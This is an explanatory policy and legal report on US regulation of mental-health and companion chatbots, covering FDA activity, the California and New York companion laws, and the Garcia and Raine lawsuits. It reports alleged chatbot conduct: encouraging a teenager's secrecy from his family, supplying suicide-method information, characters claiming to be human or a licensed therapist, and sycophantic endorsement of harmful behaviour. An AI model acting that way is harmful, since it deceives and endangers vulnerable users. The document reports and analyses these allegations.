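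This is some evidence that software built for therapy can provide it better than the underlying model alone, as Slingshot also claims. But the raters judged how good a single session looked on paper, and nobody measured whether the volunteers got better. The study also used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, now several generations old, so current general assistants may have closed some of the gap.

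Limbic's published tests of its risk detector are less reassuring. It scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that combines the share of risky messages the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine. If those two shares were equal, the detector would miss about three risky messages in ten. Clinicians also supervise Limbic's patients, but an app without such staff would depend on its detector.

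Not every result from 2026 is positive, as Shroff (2026) reports in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*. Neither this failure with one group of patients nor Therabot's success shows whether therapy chatbots work in general. Older reviews cited by California's committee staff found small to moderate benefits, roughly half the size of those from conventional CBT, mostly among people with mild or moderate problems.

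### The FDA's November 2025 meeting

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a large language model, that treats major depression in adults who aren't in therapy. In the scenario, the patient has refused every referral to a therapist but will try an app.

According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), committee members thought such a product could widen access and shorten waits. They worried about missed signs of self-harm, invented advice, dependence on the chatbot, and behaviour that drifts as the model changes. They wanted trials with a better comparison than a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used and which is its main weakness. They also wanted makers to measure how often a product misses a safety problem, and to have clinicians oversee it at first.

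The FDA then asked about selling the product without a prescription. Members would consider this only for people with an existing diagnosis and mild depression, and only with strong evidence. They were much more worried about a chatbot that diagnosed people by itself, because it would have to rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts. They didn't think current systems could do this reliably.

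The committee's members were most cautious about young people, for whom they wanted large separate trials and continuous clinical oversight. For this purpose the agency counted anyone aged 21 or under as a child or adolescent, so the group would have included the 19-year-old in Illinois, who is an adult under state law. The committee's brief did not cover general assistants that the same person might use.

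Outside speakers disagreed about how strict the agency should be. Jacobson warned against rules that tie a chatbot to a single diagnosis or allow it only on prescription, since patients often have several conditions and many already use unregulated language models. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research wanted randomised trials and rejected the 510(k) route as too weak. She also criticised the distinction between wellness products and devices, because a vulnerable user can quickly move from a mild problem to a crisis.

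### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has authorised no generative mental-health device since the meeting. Moen checked in late September 2026 and found none among the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list. The FDA had also issued no guidance specific to digital mental health, and a planned document on the clinical evidence for such treatments had no publication date.

The FDA has cleared other kinds of apps. In July, Motivista, a prescription smartphone app from Click Therapeutics, received 510(k) clearance for use alongside clinician care to treat the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Kuntz (2026) reports in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista* that a phase 3 trial supported the clearance. Motivista doesn't hold open-ended conversations, so a company like Slingshot can learn little from its clearance about how the agency would judge a chatbot.

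The FDA has since taken two steps that matter more for chatbots. In August it published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices and asked for comments on how to test and monitor them (FDA (2026)). It also runs a pilot called TEMPO, in which a few companies treat Medicare patients and collect data on the results while the agency refrains from enforcing requirements such as premarket authorisation.

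MedTech Dive reported that Limbic and another behavioural-health company, SonderMind, had joined the pilot. Limbic's service, Unpacked, uses an AI voice to deliver CBT by telephone to people with anxiety or depression. Sessions last 20 minutes, and licensed clinicians review them, receive safety alerts and can take over. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, among others.

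Innolitics infers from Limbic's place in the pilot that the FDA found the evidence sufficient to allow Unpacked on the market. But the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated how effective the selected devices are for their uses in the pilot. Unpacked is therefore legally on sale as a treatment, under supervision and on a trial basis, without the proof that the FDA would normally require first.

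### Does this punish honest labels?

Suppose two companies build the same chatbot on the same model. One calls it a treatment for depression, tests it and publishes its failures. The other calls it a friend for hard days. The first company faces FDA review and can't offer its product in Illinois or Nevada. The second probably avoids review as long as its advertising stays vague, and has a better chance of staying in both states. Users learn less from the second label, and the company behind it has less reason to run a trial, since advertising a good result would bring in the regulator. Earkick is a small real example of a company that changed its label and left the product in place.

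The usual reply is that companies should have to prove a claim to treat an illness because people act on it. Someone who believes an app treats depression may put off seeing a doctor, while someone who downloads a self-care panda app may expect less from it. Medicine already works this way, since a company must run trials to sell a pill for depression but not to sell a calming tea. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the FDA's advisers that any AI therapy tool should go through rigorous trials, and that the agency had previously cleared digital devices on limited evidence.

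The reply is right that treatment claims should be proven. Exempting treatment chatbots from review because ChatGPT doesn't need it would leave patients with two unproven products. But the comparison with tea fails in one respect, because a general assistant can spend an hour advising someone about whether to go on living. The makers of treatment apps are right that the label is a bad guide to this risk. That is a reason to put some duties on companies whose chatbots have such conversations, whatever the label, but it is still fair to require proof of treatment claims.

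The complaint is stronger against Illinois than against the FDA, whose route is slow and expensive but open to a company with good evidence. Jacobson objected that Illinois offers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws on behalf of social workers, replied that offering a bot to people with serious problems because therapists are scarce is "such a privileged position". His point is strong when the alternative is a therapist, but the FDA's imaginary patient, who refuses therapy and would try an app, would otherwise get no treatment.

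Unpacked is an awkward case for both sides because clinicians supervise it and the federal government pays for its use. An Illinois psychologist couldn't lawfully put patients on it, even with supervision. California's vetoed bill would have required a licensed professional to review and approve its use, because a place in the TEMPO pilot is neither FDA approval nor clearance.

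## California and New York: safety duties for companion chatbot operators

Most of the rules so far don't apply if a company avoids the word "therapy". New York and California have also passed laws that depend more on how a chatbot behaves than on how its maker describes it. These laws require safeguards from the day the operator offers the chatbot, so a regulator doesn't have to wait until someone is hurt.

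### New York's first companion law

New York passed its first AI companion law with its 2025 budget, and the duties began on 5 November 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), bars anyone from providing an AI companion to users in the state unless it has a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the protocol detects either, the user must be referred to a crisis service such as the 988 line.

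The operator must also tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. This notice must appear when an interaction starts (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues.

Both duties protect adults as well as children. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that users can't sue under the law. The state attorney general can seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, which goes into a suicide-prevention fund. The daily rate is easier to apply than Illinois's undefined "violation", but it caps the penalty at about $5.5 million for an operator that ignored one of the duties for a year, regardless of how many users it had.

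An operator doesn't necessarily break the law when its detector misses one message, because the law requires only reasonable efforts. The attorney general would have to show that the protocol was inadequate, probably by testing the chatbot on many similar messages.

### California's SB 243

California's law, which Senator Padilla wrote the year before SB 903, has applied since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website, which New York doesn't require.

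The other duties to adults are light. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, then remind the user of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. For these users, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

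Neither law defines what counts as an expression of suicidal thoughts, so "life feels pointless" may not qualify under either. SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, and clinical screening questions usually start with a wish to be dead, which the 19-year-old hasn't expressed. Sending a referral would be cautious, but an operator that didn't send one would have a reasonable defence.

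From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued and what protocols they have. The office will publish the data, but the referral counts will be hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 users of each of two chatbots express suicidal thoughts. One chatbot's detector catches 900 of them and raises 9,000 false alarms, so its operator reports 9,900 referrals. The other's catches 300 and raises no false alarms, so its operator reports 300. Neither count shows how many people the detector missed. The law also limits the report to the listed items, which don't include the number of users, so the office can't calculate a referral rate.

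Unlike New York's law, SB 243 gives users the right to sue. Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can seek an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The $1,000 minimum helps people whose injuries are small or hard to value in money. But if the 19-year-old gets through the night unharmed, it is doubtful that a missing referral counts as an injury. An operator could also argue that it maintained a sound protocol and that one missed message didn't violate the law.

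### Is a general assistant a companion chatbot?

New York's first law probably doesn't apply to a general assistant that remembers earlier conversations and talks warmly about whatever the user brings up. Under that law, an AI companion must be designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and it must do all three of the following: retain information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. A general assistant with memory easily meets the first and third conditions, but it may not meet the second, because an assistant that asks "how long have you felt this way?" is usually responding to something the user wrote.

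New York also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. To claim this exclusion, OpenAI could cite its statistic that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. The state could respond that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has advertised that ChatGPT can "act like a friend". The closest thing to official guidance is Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement, which describes companions as systems that may remember personal details, adapt their personality and aim to keep users engaged (reprinted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*). That description fits many general assistants, but it can't replace the statute's three conditions. Hochul also sent AI companies an open letter about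 the law when it took effect, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

California's definition is much easier to meet. Whatever the operator's purpose, it covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The main exception is for bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, and people use general assistants for far more than that. Before Newsom signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it might cover business assistants, as well as study aids that encourage students to persist.

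The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill that uses the same definition, also concludes that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. It cites their first-person manner, emotional language, memory and flattery. TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill as drafted, agreed that the definition covers general-purpose systems and objected to that. A court wouldn't have to follow either reading, and an analysis from 2026 is weak evidence of what legislators meant in 2025.

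OpenAI hasn't contested that the newer law, SB 1119, covers ChatGPT. In a letter to Newsom supporting the bill, OpenAI (2026) praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory" in ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, which suggests that it expects the law to apply to ChatGPT. This doesn't amount to conceding that SB 243 governs its conversations with adults, but the company would struggle to argue that the same definition includes ChatGPT in one chapter and excludes it in another.

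### From the AB 1064 veto to Adam's Law

AB 1064, a 2025 bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or sexual interaction. Newsom called those harms abhorrent but vetoed the bill because it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products. His objection was reasonable because a language model can produce almost any text if a user pushes hard enough. The safest way for companies to comply would have been to exclude everyone under 18.

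Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan blamed industry lobbying for the bill's defeat. Her office's *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) noted that OpenAI announced erotica for verified adults within a day of that defeat. Early in 2026, OpenAI and the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. They dropped it after other advocates objected to its content and to a company writing its own rules, but legislators used the measure's framework for SB 1119.

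Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT (Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*). The enacted text replaces AB 1064's test of capability with a duty to take "reasonable measures" (GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026), so an operator can comply even if a determined teenager gets a harmful reply.

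Operators must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. California's age-assurance law, which starts to apply in 2027, helps them determine age by having phones, computers and app stores send developers a user's age bracket. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and document how it reduces them. The settings for children must turn off memory and push notifications, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Users aged 16 and 17 may have memory turned on if the operator has effective guardrails.

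The crisis duty is more detailed than SB 243's. If an operator determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent, where that is safe, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. If a child dies or is seriously harmed, the operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would help a family that later sues.

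The act also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's mental or physical health. This rule exempts chatbots designed for that purpose and regulated by the FDA as medical devices, but the FDA hasn't authorised any generative chatbot for a mental-health condition. For minors, the rule therefore works much like Nevada's ban on therapy chatbots, except that it also covers general assistants. Business groups objected that the rule doesn't distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary help. An assistant that suggests a breathing exercise to a panicking 16-year-old might be attempting treatment, although the act does allow information about abuse, bullying and other unsafe circumstances. The measures must also stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

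Large operators must have an independent child-safety audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, presumably including many of the smaller companion apps, are exempt until 2032. The auditor checks whether the operator has followed the act and reviews the operator's evidence that its safeguards work, which partly addresses the complaint that regulators see only policy documents. The public gets only a high-level summary, while the attorney general gets a fuller one and can request the whole report for cause. The act has two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, became law. Only one version requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

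A child who suffers actual harm because of a violation of the main safeguards can sue for damages, and so can a parent on the child's behalf. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, and financial harm only above $1,000. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Legislators softened the bill over the summer from a June draft that required annual audits and expressly allowed punitive damages. Gizmodo reported in *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* that OpenAI's chief executive approached the governor before the bill passed, but that it was unclear whether he influenced the changes.

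SB 1119 has a drafting problem that leaves a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors but sets no later date for the deletion, which therefore takes effect by default on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties don't start until 1 July. Between those dates, neither law will require chatbots to remind known minors to take breaks.

### New York's ban on unsafe features

On 28 October 2026, Hochul signed a second companion law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill's text and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* both give the January date, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June.

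The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. A company can claim the exemption for research or productivity tools only if its chatbot can't respond on other topics. No general assistant on the market is restricted this way, so the definition almost certainly covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although no court or regulation has settled this.

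The law lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature that operators may not offer to anyone under 18, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. The list includes promoting suicide and encouraging secrecy, but it also restricts ordinary conversation. The chatbot may not flatter the user, present personal opinions, imply a personal or professional relationship, ask unsolicited questions about feelings, or use health or personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Users can't sue, but the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

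New York's ban on remembering health information could make a chatbot less safe. If a 16-year-old writes about wanting to die on Monday and asks on Thursday how many painkillers are in a packet, the chatbot needs Monday's conversation to detect the danger. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), claiming that memory helps ChatGPT recognise concerning patterns. The company also has a commercial interest in memory, because it makes the product more useful and harder to leave. New York could have allowed an exception for safety, as California did.

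The ban on unsolicited questions is also hard to apply. In Slingshot's example, a user asks about Chicago's tallest building and Ash asks about self-harm, which might be a direct response or an unsolicited question about emotions. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that several categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

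### What adults gain

The 19-year-old lives in Illinois, where none of these laws applies. In New York or California, the result would depend on which chatbot they used and whether its operator had checked their age.

| Law | Covers a general assistant? | What a 19-year-old gets | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, November 2025 | Probably not | Crisis referral, notice at the start and every three hours | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
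| California SB 243, January 2026 | Probably | Crisis referral, notice if the chatbot could pass for human | Injured users, $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
| New York, January 2027 | Almost certainly | Protection from the twelve features until an age check | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119, mostly July 2027 | Probably | The children's protections, if the operator doesn't determine age | Public prosecutors and harmed children |

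The newer laws protect adults mostly as a side effect of protecting minors. In New York, a 19-year-old can't prove adulthood by ticking a box, because an operator may accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor. The bans on flattering users and facilitating suicide apply only until the user passes a proper age check. A verified adult who confides in a general assistant may have no protection under either New York law, since the first probably doesn't cover the assistant.

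In California, if the 19-year-old student's phone reported that its owner was over 18, only SB 243 would apply. If the operator chose not to determine anyone's age, the student would get the children's version, and its one-hour limit could end the conversation at 3 a.m. An adult can't sue over a breach of the children's rules, and the penalties depend on the number of children affected.

### Other states in 2026

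Most of the 2026 chatbot laws that Manatt Health counted require a crisis protocol, as SB 243 and the first New York law do. They differ mainly in which chatbots they cover, whether they add rules for minors and whether users can sue. Nebraska also restricts what a chatbot may claim about itself. Gluck told Levy that the approaches of California and New York could be models for other states after legislatures reconvene in 2027. California relies on risk assessments, audits and parental settings, while New York bans certain features.

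### Do notices and referrals work?

TechNet argued in the summer that there was "no empirical record" on whether SB 243 works, and the first operator reports aren't due until July 2027. That was a fair reason for caution about adding similar duties, but waiting for evidence would have left children with limited protections.

Notices may not do much. Research cited by California committee staff found that companion users often know they aren't talking to a person and still find the conversation emotionally meaningful. A reminder every three hours gives these users no new information. Minnesota's attorney general found that design features convey a sense of "humanness" despite the reminders in the product. A notice could still help someone who has started to believe that a character is real, and it costs almost nothing to add.

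The evidence for rules on design is somewhat better. A 2026 study in *Science*, described in the same analysis, found that chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot left participants less willing to resolve a quarrel and more convinced that they were right. Users also trusted such chatbots more, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem. The study concerned personal conflicts, so it is weak evidence of how flattery affects suicidal thoughts.

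A referral helps only if the person contacts the service. SB 243 requires operators to report how many referral notices they issue, but not how many people then call. SB 1119's direct connection to a crisis line is an improvement because it removes a step for someone who may have little energy. Requiring operators to report how many people use the connection would make it more useful.

Bot Mutiny found no enforcement of New York's second law as of 30 October, two months before it takes effect. Meanwhile, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on general consumer-protection statutes.

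### Free speech and Washington

The free-speech objection is weak against a required notice that the user is talking to software, because the notice is a plain statement of fact. It is stronger against rules on what a chatbot may express. New York bars output that endorses suicide but allows output that discourages it. This distinction may be sensible, but it is based on viewpoint, and in *Chiles* the Supreme Court was suspicious of a viewpoint-based rule for talk therapy. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, made a related argument about the June draft of SB 1119, saying its ban on excessive flattery was so vague that companies would censor harmless replies.

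The main question is whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. The California committee's staff rely on Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices itself. They conclude that a state can restrict an AI system operating on its own, at least until a court with authority rules otherwise. But they also quote legal scholars who think a company may be speaking through a model if a few people carefully shape its output to reflect their views. By that reasoning, a company like OpenAI, which publishes detailed rules for how its models should talk to teenagers, might have a stronger free speech claim than one that takes less care.

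Congress could settle the dispute by overriding state law, but Levy reported in late October that it was doing little to regulate AI. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI and issued an executive order against state AI laws. An order can direct federal agencies to challenge these laws, but it can't repeal them. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, expects his colleagues to defend the states' right to legislate, according to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs in face of Trump EO*. He and 41 other attorneys general, from both Republican and Democratic states, also wrote to the AI companies in December 2025 to demand safeguards such as independent audits and permanent on-screen warnings.

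OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 and three other California bills while asking Congress for mandatory national rules on advanced AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

New York's second law doesn't apply when the user is physically outside New York, which gives it some protection against the claim that it regulates the whole country. That limit wouldn't protect it from an act of Congress, whose effect on state law would depend on its wording. A statute that overrode state laws "regulating artificial intelligence" would remove all four of these laws, but it might leave in place the consumer-protection and product-liability rules that apply to every business.

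## Garcia and Raine: product liability after a death

Product liability, which courts developed for cars, tools and medicines, doesn't depend on an AI statute. Much of it is *strict*, meaning the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. A family can also sue for negligence, which requires proof of carelessness.

The families of two teenagers who died have sued, making both kinds of claim. The suit against the maker of a companion chatbot has settled, and the one against OpenAI is ongoing. No court has decided whether a chatbot caused either death, so the families' accounts remain allegations.

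### What Megan Garcia alleged

Sewell Setzer III of Florida was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took the facts from Garcia's complaint, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

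According to the complaint, Sewell became addicted to the app within a few months. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, in conversations that became romantic and sexual. He quit the basketball team and his schoolwork suffered. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the chatbot and blamed social media. Sewell had also talked with a character that presented itself as a licensed CBT therapist.

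Garcia objected to the app's design as well as to what the characters wrote. The app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report a problem and didn't let them filter out indecent content. The characters stuttered, displayed typing dots like those in a messaging app, and often insisted that they were real people. The last exchange quoted in the order doesn't mention suicide explicitly, so a crisis detector that looked only for explicit statements could have missed it.

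### When an app counts as a product

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before anyone had gathered evidence. On 21 May 2025 she let most of it go ahead.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, which would have defeated the strict-liability claims. Florida's product liability law was written with cars, water heaters and chairs in mind, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In one case that Conway cited, a mother blamed a video game after a player stabbed her son. She lost because the harm came from what the game expressed. In another, a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product because the man suing over a car crash blamed the app for distracting a driver, not for anything it expressed.

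Conway held that Character.AI is a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it. This distinction works well for the missing age check, but it is harder to apply to chatbots than to Lyft because chatbots mostly produce words. A character's stutter, for example, is a design choice that reaches the user as text. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken literally, that reasoning would turn almost any complaint about content into one about design, and a later court might draw the line more narrowly.

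The distinction between design and content would matter to a family suing over a general assistant. The family would be challenging the design if they claimed that the developer instructed the model to keep a suicidal user talking. Objecting to one cruel reply would be closer to a complaint about content, unless they could trace the reply to a decision someone made.

### Why the court would not yet call the output speech

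The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what the characters say. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller can challenge a law on behalf of customers it isn't allowed to serve. But she found that the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. It had mostly compared its characters to video game characters and people on social media, without showing how they were similar.

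The judge in *Garcia* relied on Justice Barrett's suggestion in *Moody* that First Amendment protection may weaken when software makes the choices, and said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech at that stage. The question remained open, and the company could have raised it again with evidence about how its staff shape the characters.

The free-speech group FIRE called the analysis cursory on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and pointed out that a defendant in federal court usually can't appeal immediately when a judge declines to dismiss a case. The criticism is fair in that Conway devoted only a few pages to a question that could affect every chatbot company. But the company was asking for complete immunity at the outset, and it was reasonable to want a fuller argument first.

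Conway also allowed the claims against Google, which Garcia alleged had contributed the underlying technology and specialised computing power. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### What the settlement does and does not establish

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, along with families suing Character Technologies in other states. They did not publish the terms.

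The settlement left open whether the app was defective and whether it caused Sewell's death. Companies settle weak cases to save legal costs and strong ones to avoid a jury, and outsiders usually can't tell which kind of case it was. The settlement also removed the chance of an appeal, which could have produced a ruling that other courts in the region had to follow.

Lawyers can still cite Conway's order to other judges, who may follow it or ignore it. Its practical effect is on settlement negotiations, because once a case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, which gives the company a reason to settle. A post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits and warned that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false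 hope.

### Raine: a homework helper

The second case is against the maker of a general assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC, has since filed the *First Amended Complaint*, which is the current version of their claims.

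The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son Adam's closest confidant, discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were, and gave him information about suicide methods. Their complaint blames decisions at OpenAI. It alleges that in May 2024 the company dropped a rule that ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it not to "change or quit the conversation", and that in February 2025 it took suicide off its list of disallowed content. Adam's use allegedly rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

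The Raines plead four main claims. Two are in strict liability, for defective design and for failure to warn about risks such as psychological dependence. The other two are in negligence, for the same failings. The family argues that a reasonably careful company would have tested for longer, kept the old rule, and added age checks and parental controls. They also sue for wrongful death and under California's unfair-competition law, and seek both money and a court order requiring safeguards.

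### OpenAI's defences

In its answer to the complaint on 25 November 2025, OpenAI stated that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). This is evidence that the safeguard kept working, but also that the system recognised the danger each time and kept the conversation going. In the complaint, the family argues that hotline messages gave a false impression of safety, and alleges that ChatGPT often gave no warning at all.

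OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the death, and this is probably its best defence. According to its filing, quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, Adam had reported recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT.

OpenAI bases two other defences on its terms of use. It argues that Adam used ChatGPT in ways it had not authorised, and it relies on a clause limiting its liability. Neither defence looks strong. Manufacturers generally have to plan for misuse they can foresee, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some of them will be suicidal teenagers. Courts are also reluctant to let terms of use defeat a claim over a death, especially when the user was a minor.

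Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* reports that OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for users' posts. That protection fits poorly because ChatGPT writes its own replies. Even social media companies, which do carry other people's posts, can't always rely on it. Mekelburg, in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, reports that a California judge refused to apply Section 230 to claims that didn't seek to hold a platform liable for allowing content to exist.

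### Where the case stands

On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits and paused them all until a single judge could take charge. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order doesn't give their reasons, but a family with one of the earliest cases had an obvious interest in not waiting for the others. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the order doesn't address the merits.

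Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court at a July hearing that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, and expected the litigation to last for years. In October the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits, including one for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on 1 December, describes families still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death.

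### What the Raines would have to prove

For their strict-liability claims, the Raines must first show that ChatGPT is a product. Conway's ruling applied Florida law and doesn't bind a California court. In California, a state judge handling suits against social media companies decided that their platforms are not products, but let the families sue for negligence. A federal judge there accepted that particular features of a platform, rather than the whole platform, could support a product claim. If the San Francisco court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, the Raines lose their strict-liability claims but could still try to prove negligence.

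The plaintiff must also show a defect, and California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines argue that nobody expects a homework tool to become a child's confidant and then help him plan his death, or expects its safety features to weaken during a long conversation, which OpenAI has acknowledged can happen. The second test weighs the design's risks against its benefits. If the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the burden can shift to the company to prove that the benefits were greater. In many other states, the plaintiff must show that a safer design was feasible.

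The complaint's main alternative design is ChatGPT's old rule of refusing to discuss self-harm. That design was clearly feasible, since OpenAI had used it, and the family alleges that the company still blocked requests for copyrighted material in this way. It is harder to say whether the old rule was safer. A blanket refusal protects someone asking for instructions but shuts out someone who wants to talk. If the 19-year-old in Illinois wrote that life feels pointless and got "I can't help with that", they might close the app and tell nobody.

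It may be easier to defend a narrower alternative in which ChatGPT keeps talking, never discusses methods, and brings in a human after repeated warning signs. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Even a system that acted only on those 23 flags could have brought in a human.

OpenAI could reply that such a system has to work for all its users. Suppose they send a billion messages a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000 with high confidence. That would produce 100,000 false alarms a day, and some would tell a parent that a child who was writing a short story is suicidal. The company could reduce the number by acting only when an account was flagged several times, and Adam's account would still have met that threshold. A jury could reasonably decide that this was a feasible design, but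 it would need evidence of the real error rates, which the family would have to get from OpenAI.

### Causation when the user was already unwell

The user's unusual vulnerability is not a defence, but the family must still show that the defect caused the death. In California, the defect must have been a "substantial factor" in the death, and it normally isn't one if the death would have happened anyway.

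Statistics showing that chatbots do harm may not help a family much in court. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 10,000 people with a certain history would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot and 15 would with one. The chatbot would then be responsible for five of the 15 deaths. Any one of the 15 people would more likely than not have died anyway, so a family relying only on those statistics would lose. Statistics alone meet the usual standard of proof only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk.

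Families therefore depend heavily on the transcripts. In most suicides, nobody has an hour-by-hour record of what the person was thinking. A transcript can show someone moving from vague despair to a plan, and what the chatbot wrote at each step. It can also hurt the family's case. OpenAI has used Adam's statements about his earlier years and, MLex reports, his statements that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

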